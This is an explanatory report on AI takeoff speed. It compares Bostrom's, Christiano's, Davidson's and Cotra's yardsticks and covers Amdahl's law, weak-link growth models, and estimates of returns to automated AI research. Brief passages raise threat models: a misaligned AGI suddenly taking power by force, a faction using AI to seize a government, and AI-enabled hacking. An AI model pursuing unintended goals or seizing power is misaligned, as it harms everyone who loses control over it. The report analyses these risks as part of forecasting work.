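# Takeoff speed after AGI: which processes would accelerate, which would not, and whether institutions could keep up

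## What takeoff speed means and how it is measured

Takeoff speed is how fast artificial intelligence, or its effect on the world, grows around and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Forecasters argue about it because it determines how much time everybody else has to react. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of the transition for the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time to notice and respond to early accidents, and to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous themselves. He adds that it leaves less time for the technology to spread, which makes it more likely that one company or country will end up far ahead of the rest.

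### AGI and superintelligence

Davidson counts as cognitive every part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's cognitive tasks include seeing and hearing the problem and deciding, second by second, what to do next. Definitions of AGI differ on how much of this AI must manage. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a much lower bar than "virtually all". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, quoted that definition in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 and complained that the term "practically begs to be watered down". She proposed a milestone that is harder to dilute, a self-sufficient AI population with enough chips, power plants and robots to keep copying itself if every human died. Cotra thinks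 this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed with her in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, arguing that it might never happen.

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats AGI and superintelligence as ranges on one continuum, whose far end is a theoretical ideal called Universal AI. The length of a takeoff therefore depends partly on where the forecaster marks its start and end. Cotra suspects that this already distorts the debate, because people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to use the term for less capable systems and so report a longer gap between AGI and radical superintelligence.

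### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve as AI systems collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how long it takes AI's effect on the world to grow from significant to transformative, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth would count as transformative.

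Capability takeoff can be faster or slower than impact takeoff. If regulation and safety worries keep advanced AI out of the economy, and those barriers erode over decades, a fast capability takeoff produces a slow impact takeoff. If better AI is also quicker to adopt, a slow capability takeoff can produce a fast impact takeoff. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation holds AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned AGI, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, suddenly takes power by force. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff, and harder to forecast because more things influence it.

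Davidson measures AI capability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" do a task if the necessary engineering and reorganisation would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year. The main measure of takeoff speed is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. In the summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that this takes under a year and about a 60% chance that it takes under five, even if progress has no sudden jumps. Because the measure counts what AI could do, AI's capability would still have grown if firms left the first 20% of tasks to human staff for a long time. Davidson concedes that nobody can measure these percentages directly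 today.

### Doubling time

Most other yardsticks rest on doubling time, the time a quantity takes to become twice as large. An economy that produces 100 units a year and grows by 3% a year reaches 200 after about 23 years. At 19% a year it gets there in four years, and at 100% in one. (For a yearly growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g).)

World output used to take much longer to double. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, lists estimates that it doubled over the 600 years to 1570, the 200 years to 1765, the 100 years to 1860 and the 15 years to 1975. Doubling times then stopped shrinking. Davidson's figures, from a different data set, also reach a minimum of 15 years, between 1962 and 1977, and rise to 19 years for 2000 to 2019. The older numbers are reconstructions, and economists who doubt that growth will speed up again tend to think them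 too uncertain to rely on.

### Three yardsticks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff speed in *Superintelligence* (2014) as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff in Bostrom's scheme lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but could not rule out a slow one. Bostrom reasoned that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, and expected the effort to rise steeply once AI supplied most of it. However, intelligence has no agreed unit, so two observers of the same events could disagree about when the takeoff ended.

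*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy, which statisticians already measure. A takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. The name is a little misleading, because a slow takeoff in this sense brings large changes earlier, with AI weaker than AGI transforming the economy before AGI arrives. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, arguing that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than the finished version, and that a worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. Nuclear weapons are the main historical exception. The best counterargument Christiano knew of was that chimpanzees and humans look like slightly different versions of one design but have had very different effects on the world. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness at science,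 whereas companies will select early AI systems for that kind of usefulness.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that smooth progress can still fail this test. Christiano replied with a simple model. Suppose AI can replace human work perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, taking the total from two to four times human output. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output. With some growth in human output as well, the economy slightly more than doubled, so the takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is half of human output. The economy has then grown by only about half over the preceding four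 years, so the takeoff is fast even though growth is smooth throughout.

Christiano once gave a fast takeoff by this test a 30% chance, and raised that to 40–50% in the reply, with nearly all of it on futures close to the boundary. The result also depends on how much one values research on AI relative to other mental work. Davidson avoids a single cut-off by comparing each doubling time with the next. If doublings take 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. None of the doublings since 1913 has had a ratio as high as 2.

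Cotra's newer measure, from *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence, early 2026), uses technological progress instead of economic output. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, over roughly the last 20 years. She then asks how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year would bring once AI does all the intellectual work. This is closer to what people picture when they worry about a takeoff, but it requires judgement because no statistical office measures technological progress this way.

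Different measures of takeoff speed can give very different results for the same future. In one hypothetical scenario, AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks arrives in January 2028, AGI in January 2030 and superintelligence in June 2030. Factories and customers change more slowly, so world output doubles between 2031 and 2034 and first doubles within a single year in 2037. Physical technology advances as much in 2030 as it used to in three years, and as much in 2035 as it used to in twenty.

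| Yardstick | What it measures | Result for this future |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI to superintelligence | Five months: moderate |
| Davidson | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Two years |
| Christiano | Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Slow |
| Cotra | Years of physical progress per calendar year | 3, rising to 20 over five years |

Someone who says that takeoff will be slow and someone who says that it will take five months could both be describing this future.

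### The case against GDP

Measuring takeoff speed by GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces in a year) has a weakness, because decisive events may happen before output rises. Output rises after firms have bought a technology, reorganised around it and built the equipment it needs. Seizing a government or releasing an engineered disease requires much less. A single AI system might be far too expensive to run as a replacement for office workers but still be worth the cost to a faction seeking power.

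European expansion is a loose precedent for a large shift in power without fast economic growth. By 1700 European states ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet in Davidson's figures the world economy had a doubling time of 223 years between 1500 and 1820. Davidson accepts that economic measures are lagging indicators, which is why the report leads with capability. Physical limits can also keep output low. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold as long as the stock of machines and the level of technology stay fixed.

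GDP also does not show which technologies exist. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, points out that a hundredfold rise in world GDP would not tell anyone whether people had reached other stars or whether AI could build molecular machines. Epoch AI notes that real GDP growth could even fall under full automation. One possible reason is that a good that becomes almost free carries little weight in the total, however much of it people use. Epoch AI recommends that researchers pick one technology, state their assumptions about AI, and estimate how long development would take. It knew of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of a solar power system that abundant robot labour could double in weeks.

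GDP is still useful. Davidson keeps it as the measure of impact because it correlates with military power, technological progress and productive capacity, and a sharp rise in world growth would be hard to explain by anything other than AI. Such a rise would be strong evidence of a takeoff, but ordinary growth figures are much weaker evidence of whether one has begun.

### After fully automated science

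Cotra sketches three views of what would happen if AI could do all the intellectual work of science and engineering by mid-2028. The curves illustrate opinions that people hold and are not based on a model.

In the sudden takeoff scenario, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself within months to a level no human can follow, while physical technology barely changes. Then, in months, weeks or even days, the AI produces technologies that would have taken people centuries to develop, such as molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

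In the gradual picture, the same feedback depends on machines as well as software, so the loop closes only after AI automates the production of chips, power and equipment. Outsiders would see physical signs before the fully automated scientist appeared, and the acceleration would spread over several years. Cotra stresses that even this "slow" version leads to an unrecognisable world within years.

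In the third picture, almost nothing accelerates. Automated research speeds up progress modestly or only keeps it from slowing. Cotra suspects that most people who are unworried about AI hold this view.

If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to build AGI could impose its will on the others. In the third picture, a six-month lead in AI would matter about as much as a six-month lead in any other important technology.

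People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how fast the world will change afterward. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast 80,000 Hours, published in February 2026, Cotra described people who expect AGI in 2030 but expect the years to 2050 to bring only about as much change as the last 25 did. She sees a pretty good chance that those years will bring 10,000 years' worth of change, as large as the gap between hunter-gatherers and the present. The first group points out that electricity, television and computers all arrived without lifting growth in the richest economies above roughly 2% a year. Cotra's side answers that 2% is very fast compared with 3000 BC, when growth was perhaps 0.1%. On this account, growth sped up because more people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people, and AI and robots that could make more AI and robots would restart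 that loop. The roughly 2% growth of the last 150 years is better documented than the earlier acceleration, but it comes entirely from a period in which people did the thinking.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

No AI system yet does virtually all cognitive work as well as skilled people do, though the gap has shrunk quickly. The strongest systems, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and have proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. METR's measure of the length of coding task that AI can complete alone grew exponentially for years, until the test ran short of hard enough tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, cites that trend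 in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, uses "takeoff" to mean the full automation of AI research, and gives the end of 2028 as the median date for it. Since AGI has not arrived, most evidence about what follows it consists of models, historical precedents and early measurements of less capable systems.

This evidence is easier to weigh one process at a time, because writing software, building a chip factory and passing a law have little in common except that people now do the thinking in each. For each process, the questions are whether it would speed up once AI can do that thinking, by how much, and what would hold it back if it didn't.

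## Why one slow step limits the whole process

When AI speeds up part of a process, the whole process speeds up by less, because the other steps take as long as before. Amdahl's law gives the size of the gain. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors does little for the parts of a program that have to run in sequence, and the same arithmetic applies to offices, laboratories and factories.

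### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share p of that time goes on work that becomes s times faster. That work now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a software project takes 90 days to code and 10 days to check. If AI writes the code 100 times faster, the coding takes 0.9 days and the checking still takes 10. The whole project takes 10.9 days instead of 100, so it is about 9 times faster.

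Checking used to take a tenth of the project's time and now takes more than nine-tenths, so making the AI even faster would hardly help. Something similar happened with code review at Anthropic once AI wrote most of the company's code. If writing were instant, the project would still take 10 days, a speed-up of 10. Having AI do more of the work would help much more. If it did 99% of the job 100 times faster, the whole job would run about 50 times faster.

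The law assumes that every batch of code needs the same amount of checking by the same method. A company could move programmers to checking, or find a way to manage with less of it. An economy has far more flexibility than a single project, so economists need a way to measure it.

### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A bakery short of bakers can buy a bigger mixer, but a bakery short of flour can't make up for it by hiring more bakers. Formally, σ is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When one input gets cheaper and σ is above one, firms buy so much more of it that its share of their spending rises. If σ is below one, its share falls.

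The standard formula is the constant-elasticity production function. For machines K and labour L it is

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output and a is the weight on machines. When σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a · L^(1−a). The example starts with one unit of each input and a weight of one-third on machines, so output is also 1. Machines then become abundant while labour stays fixed.

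| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the machines | Output with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 16 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 4.6 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

Adding machines can raise output without limit if σ is at least one. Below one, output has a ceiling, and when σ is 0.3 the economy gets very close to it long before machines are 100 times more plentiful.

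Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution in real economies are below one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a survey of estimates that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer work that puts it between 0.4 and 0.7. They use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks, reasoning that the capital–labour figure is an upper bound because it includes firms' freedom to automate. They also use computers as evidence. A chip now carries about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of US private-business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because the price of computing power fell faster than the amount people bought grew.

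### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967, occurs when parts of an economy improve at different speeds. Farms and factories produce more per worker every year, so their goods get cheaper. Nursing and teaching improve slowly, but hospitals and schools have to pay wages that compete with the factories', so their prices rise. People don't eat enough extra food to offset its lower price, and their spending shifts towards the slow sectors. Growth in the whole economy then slows towards the pace of the sectors that improve least.

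Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, output depends on many essential tasks that substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of substitution below one), and people do each task until firms automate it. If firms automate a fixed share of the remaining human tasks each year, growth settles at a steady rate, 2% in their example, even as the automated share approaches 100%. Workers end up doing almost none of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the little they do is scarce and essential.

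Growth in this model does take off if machines do every task. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and each improvement in technology raises the growth rate. If machines also do all the research, income in the model can become infinite in finite time, which economists read as a sign that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

Aghion and colleagues list several things that could limit growth. New ideas may get harder to find, however intelligent the researcher. Inventors may lose their incentive if the next invention immediately wipes out their profits. Some essential inputs face physical limits, such as Carnot's theorem, which caps the share of heat that a power plant can turn into work. Intelligence could therefore grow explosively without output doing the same, unless the superintelligence found ways to speed up the physical tasks too. As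 a caution, they note that arithmetic became more than 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016 while economic growth did not accelerate.

### The growth path with weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". Their preliminary paper estimates how much automation contributed to past growth. They had an OpenAI research tool list the essential tasks in American industries and judge when machines took over each one. For private business as a whole, the automated share of tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the US would have lost about 87% of its later productivity growth, because weak links soon limit the gains from better machines when the list of automated tasks stays the same.

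Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the true rate of automation were half what the tool reported, that lower bound would drop to 0.1 percentage points.

They then calculate how much unlimited AI would add to GDP if every other task stayed as it is. GDP is multiplied by (1/(1 − share))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where "share" is the automated work's share of GDP. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited automation of it adds about 2% at σ = 0.5 and less at σ = 0.3. They assume cognitive work is a third of GDP, as in the table above, so automating it raises GDP by a little under 20% at σ = 0.3. The result is very sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.75, GDP rises to about 3.4 times its original level, not far from the fourfold gain in Davidson's growth model.

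Their full model adds a feedback loop. Research makes machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The strength of the loop comes down to a single number, Φ (phi):

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. Above 1, it keeps accelerating. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two settings:

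- If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, firms automate 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year and Φ is 0.95. Growth of income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. Growth is heading for 19% a year, but it gets there extremely slowly.
- If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, the automation rate is about 4% and Φ is about 2. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

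If people must always do a few per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the model's assumed rate of human improvement. In the historical setting, growth looks the same as under full automation for the next 75 years, so growth statistics could not distinguish the two during that time.

Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains won't come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Harm can come sooner, because damage to a single link can be very serious. For example, a criminal with an AI that is superhuman only at software could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

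### If machines can do every task

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, accept that capital and labour are complements today and see no sign in the data that this is changing. They ask what would happen if machines could replace people throughout production. In the simplest case, output is Y = A·K + B·L, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is what one worker produces in a year. If A is 0.5 and owners reinvest 60% of what the machines produce, the stock of machines grows by 30% a year before wear and tear, without new inventions or more workers. If A also rises, growth accelerates.

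Land and minerals could become the new bottleneck, but natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. Trammell and Korinek show that if that share stays fixed, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can make more of. Today that input is labour, which earns about two-thirds of income, so 1% technological progress supports 1.5% growth. After full automation it would be land, and with a 5% share the same progress would support 20% growth. If resources were much harder to replace than a fixed share implies, growth would eventually slow again.

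Automating research alone has a weaker effect in that analysis, because ideas get harder to find and some experiments have to wait for others. Automating research might still bring full automation of production closer.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use 30% a year as the threshold for explosive growth. They calculate that an economy that saves a fifth of its output would pass it if the computing hardware and electricity for an AI worker cost $15,000 or less. That was roughly the cost at 2023 prices if the AI needed as much computation as the human brain does by a middling estimate. With a tenfold higher estimate, explosive growth looked unlikely at those prices. The calculation leaves out the robot bodies needed for physical work.

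They also argue that growth could be explosive even if people kept some of the tasks, because workers and equipment would move to those tasks. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost and everyone moves to the other 10%, so each remaining task gets ten times the effort. Output then rises by a factor of (1/0.1)^(1/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.5 that is 100-fold, compared with 10-fold under the formula that holds other tasks fixed. At σ = 0.3 it is about 27-fold, compared with 2.7-fold. At σ = 0, where tasks are needed in fixed proportions, output still rises 10-fold, which is Amdahl's limit for a job that is 90% automated.

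This calculation is generous because it assumes that programmers could become electricians and nurses, and that AI would be practically unlimited at the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI only added nine times the existing input, output could rise at most tenfold. The gain also happens only once, so its effect on growth depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold rise over 17 years means growth of about 31% a year, but over 80 years it means less than 6%.

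Most of the gains would probably come late and quickly. At σ = 0.5, output in this model quadruples each time the share of tasks left to humans halves. If firms automated one percentage point of tasks a year, the first quadrupling would take 50 years, with growth under 3% a year. Later, when the human share fell from 2% to 1%, output would quadruple in a single year.

### Where the two sides part

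According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the two groups forecast such different growth largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints. The size of σ is only part of the disagreement, since Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth at σ = 0.3, provided that machines eventually do everything. The two groups differ mainly on how soon, if ever, machines will be able to do every essential task.

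Jones and Tonetti infer the speed of automation from history and doubt that machines will soon calm a confused dementia patient through the night, rewire an old building or run a kindergarten class. Trammell and Korinek answer that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that match all of them can do any task people can, including tasks nobody has invented yet.

The speed of automation matters as well as its end point. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post responding to a version of the model, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in that version's fastest scenario, mainly because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. According to Trammell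 and Korinek, this could happen if firms automate tasks faster than they can build machines. Machines then become the scarce input, and every extra machine is as useful as an extra worker.

The case for weak links has better evidence for the next few years, because it uses measured elasticities and every economy so far has relied on people. It is a weaker guide to a world with AGI, since nobody has ever automated most cognitive work within a decade. But AGI alone doesn't meet the condition for explosive growth, because it leaves physical tasks undone, and laws or distrust could keep people in some cognitive ones. If people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks and σ were about a third, output could rise about eightfold, or roughly 11% a year over two decades. Erdil and Besiroglu think this scenario is pessimistic but accept that it could block explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread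 automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Three questions to ask of any process

The same reasoning works for a laboratory, a factory or a parliament, and it comes down to three questions.

1. **What share of the process can AI do?** This is p in Amdahl's law. If people must keep 10% of the work and nobody reorganises it, the process can run at most ten times faster.
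2. **Can anyone replace the rest, or do it in parallel?** A hundred reviewers can split a pile of code between them. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years with any number of doctors. Steps that must follow one another take up serial time, and extra workers can't shorten it.
3. **Does the output feed back into the input?** Without feedback, automation gives a one-time gain. With feedback, each round can make the next one faster. Robots can build more robots, and Binder's growth rates for robot-built industry depend on how quickly they do it. A court that clears its cases sooner doesn't get any extra judges from doing so.

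AI research has an unusually direct feedback loop, because better AI software can go straight to work on improving AI software.

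## AI systems improving AI software

The software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software, needs no extra chips. The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

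The process in which AI designs and builds its own successors with little or no human work is now usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising the term. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because improvements might get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

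### One trip round the loop

AI software includes a model's design, its training method and data, and the programs that run it efficiently on chips. An improvement starts with an idea, for example that a model would learn faster if it saw its training examples in a different order. Somebody codes the change and tests it, usually by training two small models, one with the change and one without. Most ideas fail, and those that work go into the next large model.

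Researchers measure the gains as software efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same ability with half the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the computing power needed to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Once AI does the research, better AI software speeds up further research, creating a feedback loop. This doesn't happen while people do the research, because better software doesn't produce more human researchers. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100,000 AI researchers. If new software halves the computing power each one needs, the company can run 200,000 on the same chips, or keep 100,000 and make each one more capable. Either way, it should find the next improvement sooner. Each round of this loop could take months or less because it requires no new factories, whereas feedback through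 new chips takes much longer.

### What r means

Economists describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

rate of improvement in A = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is software efficiency and R is research effort. λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. It equals 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and is lower if they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other. β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

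If AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and nothing is lost from parallel work, the loop speeds up when r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is less time when r is above 1.

If r is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times the work, and twice as many workers take 0.89 times as long to finish it. If r is 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.69 times the work, and twice as many workers take 1.35 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

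| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 14 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

Even with r at 0.7, software would improve a thousandfold in under five years. Progress that slows over time can still be fast if automation gives it a high starting speed.

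With r at 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about nine months, which can't happen. One obstacle is the time each round of improvement takes. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of each round rapidly approaches zero. If training a new model always takes at least two weeks, for example, a new generation can't arrive every few days. Ord adds that growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

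### Estimates of r

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known estimates in 2024. For several kinds of software with long records, they compared growth in efficiency with growth in research effort, using proxies for effort such as the number of people publishing in a field. The ratio was roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and roughly 1.4 for image recognition, so the results fell on both sides of 1.

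Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson relied heavily on those figures in 2025 to argue that a software intelligence explosion is plausible. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, then used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance for more than ten years.

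Cunningham and colleagues estimate r more directly. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume both triple every year, which makes r exactly 1, the boundary between progress that speeds up and progress that fades. The result is sensitive to these inputs. The published estimates of efficiency growth they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold for the whole process of developing a model. If effort still triples each year, these imply r of about 0.4 and 2.1.

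All of these figures come from a period in which people did the research and computing power grew quickly. If extra chips produced some of the progress, crediting it all to researchers overstates r. But counting only the extra AI copies that better software allows understates the loop's strength, because the copies also get smarter. The evidence is not enough to determine whether r is above 1.

The loop also stops when the software can't get much better. Human learning gives a rough idea of how much room is left. On a middling estimate, the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over 30 years, and the largest AI training runs already use hundreds of times more than that. Human learning might not be near the limit either. Davidson and Houlden assume that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI fully automates the research, enough for at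 least 20 doublings.

Some parts of the software have much less room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which can at most double its efficiency. AI may improve the parts that are easy to test and then stall on the others, so Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" in AI progress.

### Whether computing power stops the loop

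AI systems that do AI research need chips to run on and chips for their experiments, and a chip can't do both at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used to develop models in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models it released. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

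Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a simple formula for the trade-off between labour and R&D compute, the computing power available for experiments:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times the labour (2^(1/0.55)). A hundred times the labour makes progress about 13 times faster.

This makes the loop harder to sustain. Suppose r is 1.2 when research effort includes both labour and compute. Doubling software efficiency doubles the labour but not the chips for experiments, so research effort rises by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 22% longer than the last. Progress would keep a steady pace only if doubling efficiency were as useful as having 2.9 times as many researchers, which could happen if better software also made each AI researcher much more capable.

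Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. If the elasticity were 0.5 with the same weights, unlimited labour would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.2, and the feedback loop would end almost immediately.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025, using a decade of data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their basic estimate was about 2.6, meaning that companies can easily replace compute with labour. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

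How much AI researchers could speed up software progress depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. If they can, a company with millions of AI researchers could run a great many of them and choose them more carefully. If only large experiments are informative, the researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial, in which a company gives its teams different amounts of labour and compute, or a cheaper survey asking managers how much faster they would go with twice as much of either.

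Whitfill and Cunningham also wrote a note for METR (2026) on what might end an acceleration early. They considered shortages of data and computing power, and the possibility that AI gets good only at AI research. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The AI Futures Project's model

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model gave a median of 2.9 years for going from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to *The AI explosion might never happen*. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a successor, the three-stage *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

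Stage 1 ends when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecasters extrapolate METR's measure of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and guess what length would be enough. They adjust the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, and for the help AI already gives.

Stage 2 covers research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. The stage's length depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding is fully automated, and on how short the company is of compute for experiments.

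Stage 3 runs from there to superintelligence, which the project defines as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Faster coding hardly matters by this point, because the available chips limit how many experiments can be run. Progress depends mostly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

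With the model's median settings, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, about the same as r = 0.8 in the simple equation. But the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. The full model also includes a growing supply of chips, so takeoff can continue even when the software loop alone would fade. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three. The model's figures were 26% and 43%, and Lifland raised them partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production.

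The weakest part of stage 1 was the guess about task length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coding staff, or whether any finite length would. They came to prefer measuring how much AI speeds up programmers.

### The November 2026 forecast

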